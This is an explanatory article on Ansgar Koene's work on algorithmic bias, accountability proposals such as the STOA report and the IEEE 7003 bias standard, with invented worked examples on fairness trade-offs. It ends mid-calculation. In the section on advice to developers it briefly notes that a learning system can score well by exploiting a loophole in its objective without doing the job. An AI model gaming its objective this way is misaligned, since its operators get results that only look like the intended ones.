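# Ansgar Koene on algorithmic bias standards and AI regulation

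## Koene's career and his account of algorithmic bias

Ansgar Koene specializes in the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) at the professional services firm EY (Ernst & Young). He previously researched algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how computer systems treat different people or groups, at the University of Nottingham in England. He chaired the working group that developed IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering association IEEE, and he also helps write European standards for AI. Much of his work on bias concerns what the people who build and use such systems should check before the systems affect anyone.

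### From robotics to regulation

Koene has a master's degree from Delft University of Technology and a doctorate from Utrecht University, according to his profile on EY's website. His subjects were electrical engineering and computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical and computer models. For years he combined psychology, neuroscience and robotics, building biologically inspired robots to test ideas about how the brain works. According to his author profile at The Conversation, he held research posts in Utrecht, Lyon, London, Kyoto, Taipei, Sheffield, Tokyo and Birmingham before he came to Nottingham.

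Koene explained his turn to ethics in *AI Principles in Practice with Ansgar Koene*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI that seems to date from 2021. Roboticists wanted data on how children learn to walk, which child psychologists had published in journals that roboticists did not read. Koene became interested in how disciplines share information, then in the use of online data to model human behaviour, and then in what the people who produced the data would think of this use. He gave the example of a linguist who uses someone's Twitter posts to work out which region they come from. He said that talking on Twitter is a bit like talking in a pub, where you know that others can hear you but would probably object to a stranger behind you with a tape recorder.

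At Nottingham's Horizon Digital Economy Research institute, Koene worked on CaSMa, a social media analysis project. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Ansgar Koene* describes its aim as promoting ways for individuals to control their data. His attention then shifted from the collection of data to its effects because of recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, since the data people produce also shape what they see online. He told Vallet (2019) in *Ansgar Koene*, an interview for the French data protection authority, that he and his colleagues launched the UnBias project in 2016 to widen the discussion to include these effects.

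Koene joined EY's AI Lab as an assistant director at the beginning of June and kept working one day a week at Nottingham, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research. The Org's *Ansgar Koene* gives the year as 2019, which fits his remark on the podcast that he had been purely an academic until two years earlier. In July 2026, EY still listed his title as Global AI Ethics and Regulatory Leader.

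His fellowship at Nottingham has probably ended. EY's profile page lists him as a part-time Senior Research Fellow at Horizon, but Horizon Digital Economy Research calls him a former fellow in *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a news item about the standard's publication in January 2025. Horizon is the better authority on its own staff, and a later speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Ansgar Koene*, lists no Nottingham post. He is also a trustee of the 5Rights Foundation, a London charity for the rights of young people online, and advises AfroLeadership, a non-governmental organisation in Cameroon.

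### What counts as bias

*IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018), a paper about the draft standard, defines an algorithmic system as the combination of algorithms, data and the way an organisation uses the output. Together these determine what happens to people. The way the output is used matters a good deal, because the same program with the same data can be harmless in one place and harmful in another.

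Koene uses "bias" broadly. On Pondering AI he described it as a push, not necessarily negative, in a direction "that you might not be aware of". A recommender system adjusts each time someone responds to a suggestion, and its next suggestion pushes them slightly further. Koene pointed out that the resulting harm is hard to regulate because no single recommendation causes it, whereas a refused loan is a single event with an immediate effect.

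He has also put his name to a narrower definition. In early 2019 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body set up by the UK government, commissioned a review of the literature on bias. Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene (2019), in *Landscape Summary*, define algorithmic bias as something an algorithm does systematically and repeatably, with the result that a particular group is worse treated than is fair. On that definition bias is always a fault, while on the broader one somebody still has to show that the difference in treatment is wrong. (The centre published its own conclusions more than a year later. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Overview of our review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) it thanks contributors for the literature summary along with several other inputs, so its recommendations are not Koene's.)

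In their 2018 paper, Koene and colleagues say developers should look for unintended, unjustified and inappropriate bias. They do not define "unintended", which can be read in its ordinary sense as a difference that the designers did not aim for and may not have noticed. Bias is unjustified when a system treats individuals differently on criteria "for which no operational justification is given". It is inappropriate when it is legally or morally unacceptable in the society where the system operates, for instance when outcomes differ sharply by race, gender or sexuality.

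A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), whose study Rovatsos and colleagues discuss, found that Facebook's algorithm seemed to show adverts for jobs in science and technology to more men than women, although the advertiser had meant the advert to be gender-neutral. The most likely explanation was that women were a sought-after audience and cost more to reach, so an algorithm built to save money reached fewer of them. The bias was therefore unintended and had an operational justification in saving money, but it may still have been inappropriate.

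The case also exposes a weakness in the second test, which depends on whether anyone has given a reason but doesn't specify who decides whether the reason is good enough. When Koene (2017) first described the proposed standard in *Algorithmic bias*, he said it aimed to counter results that are not operationally justified. That aim alone would allow Facebook's adverts. Adding the legal and moral test closes the gap but makes more work for developers, who can write down an operational reason on their own but have to look outside the company to learn what a society finds acceptable.

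Search engines are a good test of these distinctions, because a search engine that favoured no result over any other would be useless. Ranking pages by their relevance to a query is intended and has an obvious operational reason, and nobody is wronged when a gardening page ranks low in a search for train times. Ranking people raises harder questions. Chen and colleagues (2018), in another study that Rovatsos and colleagues cover, examined how the job sites Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder rank CVs for recruiters. With other factors held constant, men had a slight advantage over women, although the sites did not collect gender. The researchers suspected proxies, meaning attributes that carry information about gender, such as the university a candidate went to or a spell of unemployment. A recruiter might well have a reason to care about both. So the bias looks unintended and perhaps justified,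 and whether it is inappropriate depends on whether one accepts that women should be disadvantaged in this way.

On Pondering AI, Koene described a different kind of failure, in which a developer trains a face recogniser on pictures from whatever photo-sharing site is convenient. If most of the site's users live in one country, most of the faces will be typical of that country, and the recogniser will work badly elsewhere. Nobody intended this, and it is hard to imagine an operational reason for recognising some customers worse than others. A mistake that leads the police to stop the wrong person is much more serious than one that missorts holiday pictures. If the developer sells the recogniser only in the country the pictures came from, most of the problem may never arise, though the recogniser could still work badly for minorities there. So one cannot tell whether the system is biased by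 inspecting the program alone.

### Where bias comes from

In his 2017 article, Koene wrote that it is "exceedingly rare" for anyone to show that biased behaviour was intentional. This lack of proof is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem, because few outsiders can inspect commercial systems. Rovatsos and colleagues call much of the literature speculative for the same reason. Still, most known cases look accidental, and the causes Koene names fall roughly into four groups.

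One source of bias is data. The records may be incomplete, incorrect or out of date, or may represent some populations badly. They may also accurately record past discrimination. In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London built a program to screen applicants and trained it on earlier decisions by its own staff. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. The program had denied interviews to up to 60 people because they were women or had names that did not sound European.

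The choice of criteria is another source of bias. US insurers based car insurance quotes more on credit scores than on driving records. In Florida, a careful driver with poor credit could pay $1,552 more than someone with excellent credit and a drink-driving conviction. The credit scores may have been accurate, but the decision to use them for this purpose needs defending. Koene and colleagues want developers to write down why each criterion is relevant and why it is legally and socially appropriate.

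Bias can also appear when someone uses a system outside the context in which its makers tested it. Many organisations buy AI tools from other companies and adapt them. A supplier that has checked for bias has checked for particular groups and a particular purpose. Koene argued on Pondering AI that the supplier's assurances apply only to those groups and that purpose, so a customer with a different use needs a new assessment.

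Finally, people misread outputs, taking a correlation for a cause or a score for a fact. Rovatsos and colleagues give the example of a probation officer who comes to believe that a risk score is objective and stops weighing it against her own knowledge of the offender. Bristol City Council, which scores young people from 0 to 100 for their risk of sexual exploitation, tried to prevent this by avoiding red, amber and green on the screen and by labelling nothing "high risk". If an organisation retrains a system on its users' judgements, any bias from the earlier stages can grow.

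### What Koene asks developers to do

On Pondering AI, Koene advised developers to know who their system will affect and what those people are sensitive about. A tool that predicts which families are vulnerable, he said, may be acceptable in one community and intolerable in another where the authorities have misused data before. He conceded that a development team cannot include a member of every affected group, so it needs some process for consulting people who know those groups.

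They should also ask whether a statistical pattern makes sense. Some of the patterns machine learning finds are worthless. For example, one could probably find a correlation between the colour of the leaves and people's tendency to fall ill. Koene raised this question about software that claims to read emotions from faces or from vibrations of the head. He said a high test score should not persuade anyone if there is no reason why the method would work.

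Designers should also check that the system does what they intended. A learning system maximises whatever numerical objective they set, and sometimes it can score highly by exploiting a loophole in the objective without doing the job. Something close to this happened with Facebook's job adverts. The algorithm did well at reaching people cheaply, but the advertiser wanted to reach men and women alike.

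The second piece of advice is the most open to dispute. Some patterns are useful before anyone can explain them, and people can find a prejudice sensible. An employer whose best staff have all been men, for example, may think it natural that a program prefers men. The test therefore works better for rejecting absurd systems than for approving plausible ones. It needs to be used with the other two pieces of advice, and in particular the discussion needs to include someone a mistake would harm.

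Rovatsos and colleagues explain why removing sensitive information often fails to prevent bias. A program that isn't given people's ethnicity can still infer it from their postcodes. Removal can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignores gender will rate women as riskier than they are. An organisation that collects no sensitive data also cannot check its results for bias. London's Metropolitan Police did not record the ethnicity of the people its face recognition trials picked out, so there was no way to tell whether the errors fell more heavily on minorities.

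In 2017, however, Koene wrote that well-designed algorithms could help to counter unjustified human bias. The 2019 review gives a modest example. At a professional services company that used an algorithm to sift 250,000 applications a year, the rate at which women passed the screening was 15% higher than under the previous manual method.

### Why fairness requires a choice

Suppose that a developer has followed all this advice and the system still treats two groups differently. Whether that is unfair depends on what one measures. Rovatsos and colleagues list three common definitions of a fair model:

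- It does not use protected characteristics, such as race or sex, or proxies for them.
- It gives groups equal proportions of positive outcomes, or equal proportions of errors.
- It is equally calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same real frequency of the predicted outcome in each group.

The second and third often conflict. In an invented example, which is not Koene's, a court applies a tool to two groups of 1,000 people, and the tool flags those it predicts will commit another crime.

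| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Flagged people who do reoffend | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

In both groups, four out of five people the tool flags will reoffend, so a judge can read a flag the same way for either group. The tool also identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in the first group who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged as non-reoffenders in the second.

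The gap follows from the different reoffending rates. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $s$ the share of reoffenders that the tool flags, and $v$ the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is then

$$f = s \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $s$ and $v$ are both 0.8, $f$ is 20% if $p$ is 0.5 and 5% if $p$ is 0.2. As long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, $f$ must differ between the groups if $s$ and $v$ are the same for both.

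Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 5% while keeping flags equally reliable would mean catching only 100 of its 500 reoffenders instead of 400. Raising the second group's rate to 20% while still catching the same 160 reoffenders would mean that half the people flagged in that group would not have reoffended. A more accurate tool would help everybody, but it could still leave the groups unequal. If it caught 400 reoffenders in the first group and wrongly flagged only 25 people, both groups would have the same false positive rate, but flags would be right 94% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second.

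The reoffending figures in the example are also assumed to be true. Real tools are trained on police and court records, and officers detect more crime in areas they patrol more heavily. If heavier policing partly explains the first group's 500, a flag that is "equally reliable" for both groups is only equally good at predicting who will get caught.

A similar disagreement arose over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in US courts that Koene had cited in 2017 as a case of apparent racial bias. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled ethnic minority defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer and some academics answered that a given score was about equally accurate for black and white offenders. In the 2019 review, Rovatsos and colleagues trace the dispute to different understandings of fairness and conclude that the trade-off is a moral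 decision, which a machine cannot make.

Somebody makes this choice, usually before the public hears of the system. Durham Constabulary in northern England built a tool called HART to help decide which offenders could enter a programme that offers an alternative to prosecution. The force thought it worse to admit a dangerous offender than to turn away a safe one, so it set the tool to miss as few dangerous people as possible and accepted that it would wrongly rate more people as high risk. Rovatsos and colleagues thought many people would probably agree with this choice, but they worried that only a small group had taken part in making it.

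## User trust and proposals for accountable algorithms

If Durham Constabulary had published its reasons for preferring false alarms to missed offenders, the public would have known about the choice. But a person whom HART wrongly rated as high risk would still have needed someone to complain to, and the police's explanation would not have obliged anyone to trust the tool.

Transparency means being able to see how a decision was made. Accountability means that someone must answer for the decision and correct mistakes, while trust is users' willingness to rely on the system. A system can easily have one of these without the others. For example, a council can publish a program's code without giving anyone a right of appeal. A company can keep its software secret but compensate everyone harmed by it. Users can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In a summary of its findings, UnBias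 (2018) reported that professionals worried that people who do not know how search engines rank pages may assume the top result is true.

Kritikos (2019), in *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?*, describes a study for the European Parliament by the French computing institute Inria. The study concluded that transparency may expose a system's faults but cannot guarantee fairness. Accountability offers no guarantee either, though strict certification and regular audits make it more likely that someone will find and fix a problem.

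### What teenagers told UnBias

In 2016, Koene and his colleagues launched UnBias, a project involving researchers at Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh. Koene was one of seven team members at Nottingham, which ran the project's "youth juries". These were workshops where teenagers learned about algorithms, discussed them and made recommendations. *Young people's policy recommendations on algorithm fairness* (Perez, Koene and colleagues, 2017) was an early paper on the youth jury method.

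According to *Youth Juries* (2018), UnBias' report for participants, the team held 27 juries with more than 250 young people between February 2017 and April 2018. Most participants were aged 13 to 17, and the juries met in places such as schools, a cinema and Nottingham Central Library. Participants discussed what an algorithm is, which facts about themselves they would share with companies, and some examples of online bias, and filled in questionnaires before and after. The first fourteen juries mainly discussed scenarios. Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues explain in *UnBias Youth Juries* that feedback on these led the team to try interactive tasks that would provoke more debate. The other thirteen juries had more activities.

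The teenagers liked recommendations for music and films but were warier of personalised news. Of those who answered the questionnaires, 84.3% wanted more control over their personal data and 65.6% wanted more influence over how digital services are run. Only 44.8% thought anyone would listen to young people about the internet they want. Although 80.4% used search engines several times a day, this is weak evidence that they trusted online services, because many complained that they could not use a site without accepting its terms.

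Most participants also thought that releasing an algorithm's code, a popular form of transparency, would not help. One said that "realistically 95% of people aren't going to even know what it means". They preferred short summaries, videos and a way to switch personalisation off. Many also wanted more regulation, although one participant doubted that people would ever agree on what was ethical.

These results show what teenagers thought after being taught about algorithms, which may differ from what they thought before. UnBias put the teaching first because its young advisers said participants would then feel more able to give an opinion. The teaching made the recommendations better informed, but the researchers' choice of examples may have influenced them. Several of the venues were in Nottingham, so the percentages may not apply to teenagers elsewhere. The 95.8% who felt they had learnt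 something were rating themselves, which is weaker evidence of learning than a test some weeks later would have been.

### Choosing between algorithms

Adults also disagreed about transparency. People from industry often regarded algorithms as commercially sensitive, whereas campaign groups called for more openness (UnBias, 2017). At a London workshop that February, most participants accepted as a starting point that fairness depends on context (UnBias, 2017). The UnBias team then tested whether people who could see how several algorithms worked would agree on which was fairest.

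Helena Webb of Oxford was the first author of both resulting papers, and Koene was a co-author. In *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, Webb, Patel and colleagues asked 39 people how a university should divide 34 coursework topics among 34 students. Each student had scored every topic from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). The participants were computer science undergraduates, computer science researchers, people with postgraduate experience in law or social science, and working professionals.

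A poster by UnBias (2017) sets out the five algorithms. One maximised the students' total score, another maximised the lowest score any student received, and another minimised the gaps between students' scores. The remaining two minimised the gaps or maximised the lowest score while keeping the total at 70% or more of the highest possible. An invented example with three students and three possible allocations shows how far apart these rules can be:

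| Allocation | Students' scores | Total | Lowest score | Sum of gaps between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 2 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 5, 5, 4 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Maximising the total selects A, and maximising the lowest score selects B. Minimising the gaps selects C, even though every student would be happier under B. The 70% condition requires a total of at least 11.2, which rules out C, so both combined rules select B.

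Participants first saw only the results of each algorithm, chose the ones they liked most and least, and discussed their choices. They then read how the algorithms worked and chose again. The algorithm that maximised the total was the most popular both times, with 27 selections and then 24, but almost half the selections went to other algorithms. For eight people, the algorithm they had liked least became their favourite. It is unclear whether the explanations changed their minds, because they had also heard one another's arguments. The sample was small, and the numerical results were not statistically significant. Although the sample was well educated, some participants without technical training needed help with the graphs and with words like "utility". When the researchers asked what else would help, people often wanted to know more about the students and the consequences, and less often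 about the algorithms.

The follow-up by Webb, Davoust and colleagues (2019), *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, changed the consequences for students. It collected 106 sets of answers, 72 online and the rest from focus groups in Austria and the UK. One scenario concerned an elective course worth 5% of a year's credit, and the other concerned medical specialisms, which would largely determine a student's career. Some of the new algorithms favoured students with better grades.

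There was again no consensus. Algorithms that protected the worst-off student received 77% of the choices, while those that maximised the total, with or without weighting for grades, received 17%. Maximising the total had been much more popular in the earlier study, which had different participants and algorithms. When the stakes rose from an elective to a medical career, many people moved towards rewarding grades. Austrian participants tended to object, citing their schools' principle of leaving no one behind. Only about a fifth of the participants came from non-technical backgrounds, so the study gives limited support to its claim that lay people can make informed choices of this kind.

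Offering people a fixed set of options is also a problem. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms that assign students, argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice unless people can take part in more expressive ways. One of Webb's participants said more bluntly that an algorithm shouldn't make this kind of decision at all. Someone who would rather create more places on the popular courses had no way to choose that.

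### Awareness cards and lost trust

UnBias also produced a deck of awareness cards as part of a fairness toolkit. On Pondering AI, Koene described simple games in which players imagine that they are the algorithm. They work out what data they would need for a task and how they could go wrong, and discuss how a seemingly free service is funded. The low-tech format suits people who would struggle to read code. But Koene warned that literacy has limits, since no one can expect a ten-year-old to foresee the consequences of posting information on social media. He thought those who understand the system should take responsibility, as adults do for children offline. *The impact of algorithmic decision-making processes on young people's well-being*, which Koene wrote with Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and others, similarly calls for governments to make designers protect users' well-being.

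A successor project, ReEnTrust, studied what could be done after a platform had lost its users' trust. It ran from December 2018 to May 2021, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEnTrust project new output*. University of Oxford's *ReEnTrust* describes plans for an online tool that would let users criticise a platform's algorithms and discuss them with the other people concerned, with AI helping to mediate. The researchers also planned surveys and "sandbox" experiments, which compare algorithms in a controlled setting, according to the University of Nottingham's *Rebuilding and enhancing trust in algorithms*. Koene left for EY six months after the project began, so its work can't automatically be credited to him.

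ReEnTrust's published aims do not establish that explanation or mediation restores trust. Its interviews and discussions with 13- to 17-year-olds explored their practical and emotional experiences online, not whether a tool can regain users' trust after failing them. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, covers a study which found that explaining automated decisions made people trust them more. A 2025 replication confirmed this, but its overall outcome was mixed because, unlike the original, it found that access to the algorithm also mattered. These findings concern trust in a decision and provide little evidence about repairing trust after a failure. Higher trust is also a doubtful goal in itself, because a persuasive explanation may lead people to accept a wrong decision that they should appeal.

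### The STOA report

Koene was the main author of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), usually called the STOA report after the parliamentary panel that requested it. The report had eight other authors and does not represent the Parliament's official position.

The paper treats transparency as a tool that is useful for some purposes but has drawbacks for others, and it considers what someone should disclose, to whom and why. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned only 11% women at a time when 27% of American chief executives were women. Reading the search engine's code would probably not have revealed this, but counting the pictures did. Accountability, by contrast, is an obligation, and it must ultimately rest with a legal person who can explain what happened and provide a remedy.

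The authors doubted that market pressure would produce either, partly because customers cannot judge what they cannot see. They proposed four policy options.

The first is awareness raising, which includes teaching people how algorithms work and attaching short standard notices, like nutrition labels, to automated decisions. Journalists would get computing resources and technical help, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. The report cites a *New York Times* investigation that drew on Uber employees and internal documents to reveal that the company used an algorithm to evade regulators.

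The second option is an algorithmic impact assessment for systems in the public sector, a procedure for finding and dealing with possible harms before an authority commits itself. The third gives a specialised regulator the job of sorting systems by risk, according to factors such as their effect on human rights, their scale and whether anyone can reverse the harm. Private systems with severe, irreversible effects would need an impact assessment too. For medium-severity irreversible effects, the provider would accept strict liability, which means paying for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness. Certification under a good standard could reduce that liability. (The discussion before the recommendations offers a similar bargain to low-risk systems, so the boundary between the tiers is not entirely clear.)

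The authors also wanted a permanent global Algorithm Governance Forum where governments and others could exchange expertise. They urged the EU to resist trade rules that would stop regulators from examining foreign companies' algorithms.

### One benefits decision

Consider an invented case. A city council wants to buy software that scans claims for housing benefit and suspends suspicious payments until the claimant sends more evidence. One claimant is a cleaner whose hours and wages change every week. Under the process in the STOA report, the following would happen:

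1. The council publishes its definition of an algorithmic system and invites comments. The definition should cover the data and the staff who act on the software's warnings.
2. Before signing a contract, it discloses what the software is for and how it will use it. If it decides that no assessment is necessary, it publishes that decision so that people can contest it.
3. It consults claimants, assesses the software for errors, bias and other harms, and publishes a plan for dealing with them. A test might show that irregular wages often trigger false warnings.
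4. It publishes a plan for giving outside researchers continuing access to the system after launch.
5. The public comments on the assessment. The council deals with the issues raised and then publishes a final version.
6. It renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.
7. If the council ignores a problem that people have raised, they can challenge it before an oversight body or in court.

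Suppose the council does all this and the software still stops the cleaner's payment. A standard notice would tell her that an algorithm was involved. Someone could then change one fact in her claim at a time to see whether her irregular wages caused the warning, without reading the code. Researchers with access to many claims could find out whether the same thing happens to other people with irregular wages.

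This would help future claimants more than it would help her. The seventh step lets people challenge the council's assessment, but her rent is due now. The report is surprisingly mild on individual decisions: a public authority "might want to identify how individuals can appeal", if appropriate. She needs a quick appeal to a person who can restore the payment, and the proposal would be stronger if it required one.

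### Costs, secrets and the limits of disclosure

Assessing and auditing algorithms takes time and money. Koene and his co-authors accept that a full assessment would be disproportionate for most private systems, so they propose tiered assessments. They also warn that outside auditing could burden researchers and affected communities with unfunded work, while internal auditors may become too close to the organisation they check. They propose public funding for an independent oversight body and payment for outside auditors. They do not specify how much money this would require, and a small council could still find the process hard to staff.

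Public authorities might recover some of the cost of assessing their algorithms when they have to answer questions about them. Students at the University of Maryland asked public bodies in all fifty US states about their use of algorithms in criminal justice. The students sometimes had to explain to the officials responsible what such algorithms were. An authority that has assessed its own systems should at least be able to answer such requests.

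Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. The paper argues that the existence of a system, its purpose and the results of an assessment are unlikely to be valuable secrets. It proposes that public authorities make suppliers waive secrecy over testing and performance before signing a contract, and that private companies be allowed to give sensitive details to the regulator in confidence. This is convincing for large public buyers, since a supplier that refuses can lose the sale, but less so for an authority with only one realistic supplier. Confidential disclosure also leaves the public relying on the regulator's word, so it supports accountability better than transparency.

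Even unlimited disclosure would have problems. It can expose personal data or help people manipulate a system, and even experts may not be able to tell from a complex model's code why it made a decision. The report therefore favors matching disclosure to its purpose, often by testing results. Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct. A description of how the software weighs the cleaner's wages is probably of little use to her unless someone can also defend stopping her payment on that basis.

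Officials may still treat an assessment as a form to complete and forget. The authors acknowledge this risk and rely on the right of challenge to prevent it. That right only works if claimants have the time, advice and money to use it.

### What became of the four options

European law has adopted parts of the package. The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk and requires public bodies to assess how many high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. These bodies must notify a regulator of the results, but the Act does not require the public comment period or the continuing access for researchers that Koene and his co-authors wanted. EU rules protect whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act, which is narrower than protecting people who expose any violation of human rights. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is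 similar to the proposed global forum.

The STOA report's recommendation of strict liability fared worse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to show that an AI system had caused their loss, but it did not include strict liability. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. A separate directive on defective products, revised in 2024, does impose strict liability on software makers, for products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself, so the cleaner could not use it to claim for her missing rent.

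## The IEEE standard on algorithmic bias

The council in the last example would need a method to assess its benefits software for bias, and Koene had begun working on one two years before the STOA report came out. He wrote in his 2017 article that he and Paula Boddington of the University of Oxford had proposed an IEEE standard on algorithmic bias. The proposal became project P7003, one of eleven ethics standards IEEE was developing by early 2018. P7003 dealt with how a system's results affect people, and a related project, P7001, dealt with making the inner workings of autonomous systems visible.

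### How the standard was made

The working group first met by teleconference on 5 May 2017, with 18 voting members. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2017) show that Koene chaired the meeting and presented an outline he had drafted with Boddington's help. Employees of Samsung and NEC took part, as did Michael Rovatsos, later Koene's co-author on the review of the bias literature. Members discussed whether the standard should cover fairness, which they thought was broader than bias, more dependent on culture and often subjective. They suggested concentrating on bias and treating fairness as background. This made agreement easier, because people can agree on how to look for differences in treatment without agreeing on which are unfair.

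Koene and colleagues reported in 2018 that the group had 78 participants by early that year, about a third each from universities, industry and civil society. Anyone could join, and only the chair and vice-chair had to belong to IEEE. Of the 39 people who gave a location, 26 were in North America or Western Europe and one was in Africa. Koene and colleagues acknowledged that the group had not yet corrected this skew, which is awkward for a standard that directs developers to find out what a society considers acceptable.

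The same paper explains how a draft becomes a standard. Once the working group approves it, IEEE invites members of its standards association who have registered an interest in the subject to vote, and at least 75% must approve. A review committee then checks that the draft complies with IEEE's rules, and the Standards Board takes a final vote by simple majority. The votes show that interested professionals find the text acceptable, but the process doesn't require anyone to show that using it reduces bias.

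Koene and colleagues expected the process to take two and a half to three years from the proposal, so the standard should have appeared by about 2020. The board did not approve it until 11 December 2024, and IEEE (2025) gives the publication date as 24 January 2025, more than seven and a half years after the first meeting.

The group's records suggest it was short of volunteers' time. Only 13 people joined the call on 9 September 2021, so they assumed they could not hold formal votes. IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Notes* (2021) also record that no section had made progress during August and that IEEE had extended the project to the end of 2023. According to IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2022), members were still reconciling different versions of the risk assessment section in November 2022, and the human factors section needed someone to take it over and rewrite it.

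Koene was still chair in October 2022, when IEEE P7003 Working Group's *P7003 Draft Minutes* (2022) record a request that section leaders send him their latest drafts. IEEE now lists Gerlinde Weger, a consultant on AI ethics, as chair. She probably took over before the text was finished, most likely before January 2025, since an undated biography on the trade site The Fast Mode calls her chair and describes her as helping to develop IEEE's standards. Koene proposed the standard and led the work for at least five years, but the final text is the work of a group whose membership had changed a good deal, as none of the 14 people on the November 2022 call had been at the first meeting.

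### From unjustified to unwanted bias

The standard's original scope, which UnBias' *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations (P7003)* reproduces, targeted "negative bias". This covered uses of information that conflict with discrimination law, and also bias against groups the law does not protect, if it reduced people's well-being and there were good reasons to consider it inappropriate. The 2018 draft replaced "negative bias" with unintended, unjustified and inappropriate bias.

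The published standard distinguishes wanted bias, which serves the system's function, from unwanted bias, which hinders that function or harms stakeholders. A stakeholder is anyone who influences the system or is affected by it. In a short summary, IEEE calls the two kinds "productive" and "harmful".

The Fast Mode's *Using Bias Intentionally in Artificial Intelligence*, an undated article about the group's thinking, gives the example of a prostate health app, which should favour men. A breast cancer app should serve both sexes, because about one in a hundred breast cancers diagnosed in the United States is in a man. The article also counts it as bias when a self-driving car trained in Germany performs badly with the streets and signs of other countries.

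The new wording handles such cases better than "unintended" did, because the prostate app's preference for men is deliberate and harmless, and a company can also discriminate on purpose. But "wanted" doesn't specify who must want the bias. The 2018 draft used legal and moral criteria from outside the company, whereas the company that builds a system largely decides its function.

The article's example of a shop that offers credit raises the same conflict as Facebook's job adverts. The shop needs a system biased against people who cannot pay, but the data behind credit scores may themselves be biased. Rejecting an applicant with a low score may then be both wanted and unwanted bias, and the definitions do not settle which should take priority.

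### A retailer's bias profile

Most of the work under the standard goes into the bias profile, a record that an organisation keeps from the system's design until its retirement. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes it as a repository for everything the organisation considers about bias.

Koene and colleagues illustrated the 2018 draft with the example of an online retailer building a system to recommend products. They suggested that customers with impaired vision might need special consideration. The details below are invented to show what the retailer would add to its profile at each step of the published standard.

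The retailer starts by writing down its requirements, which cover the system's purpose, the bias the retailer wants and how much unwanted bias it will accept. It should do this early, because a team that has already seen its test results will be tempted to choose a limit that the system meets.

The next step is to consider the stakeholders. Customers with impaired vision are an obvious group, but sellers are also stakeholders because a recommender can make their products hard to find. Some sellers post photographs with hardly any text, and these listings are useless to customers whose computers read the page aloud.

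The retailer then considers whether its data represent these people. The 2018 paper describes checking that the test data include enough customers from each group. That is difficult here, because a shop does not normally know which customers have impaired vision and may have good privacy reasons not to ask. The data can also be misleading. If the system treats time spent on a page as a sign of interest, it will overestimate the interest of customers who use software that reads pages aloud, because the software makes most visits longer.

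In the risk and impact assessment, the retailer asks how likely each problem is, whom it would hurt and how badly. A poor suggestion for socks hardly matters, but if the retailer also uses recommendations to offer discounts, customers with impaired vision may pay more.

Before release, the team tests the system against the limits it set. In Bot Populi's *Regulating for Bias in AI*, Koene recommended testing by changing one fact at a time, such as race. This kind of test could help the cleaner. The retailer could replay the same shopping session with normal page times and then with the longer times a screen reader produces.

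Evaluation continues once the system is in use, because customers and products change. The retailer repeats its tests at regular intervals and reopens the profile if it wants to use the system somewhere new. The 2018 paper gives different age ranges and product types as examples of changes that might need more testing.

| Step | Sample entry in the bias profile |
|---|---|
| Requirements and limits | Favouring products like those a customer has bought is wanted. The share of customers who get a useful suggestion may differ by at most 5 percentage points between screen reader users and others. |
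| Stakeholders | Customers who use screen readers or magnifiers; sellers whose listings have little text; staff who choose which products to promote. |
| Data representation | Our records do not show who uses a screen reader. Time on page may mislead the system. We will recruit 200 volunteers who use one and 200 who do not. |
| Risk and impact | Poor suggestions are likely but minor. Missed discounts would be more serious, so we will not offer discounts through recommendations. |
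| Evaluation before release | In the first test, 18% of screen reader users got a useful suggestion, against 30% of others. We removed time on page and tested again: 27% against 30%. |
| Evaluation in use | Repeat every six months and after any redesign. The accessibility manager reviews complaints. Reassess before adding medicines. |

The profile has already done some good, since the team found the trouble with page times and fixed it. The second test looks like a pass, but it is weaker than it seems. If each volunteer judged one list of suggestions, the margin of error on the gap (at 95% confidence) is

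$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{200} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200}} \approx 0.09$$

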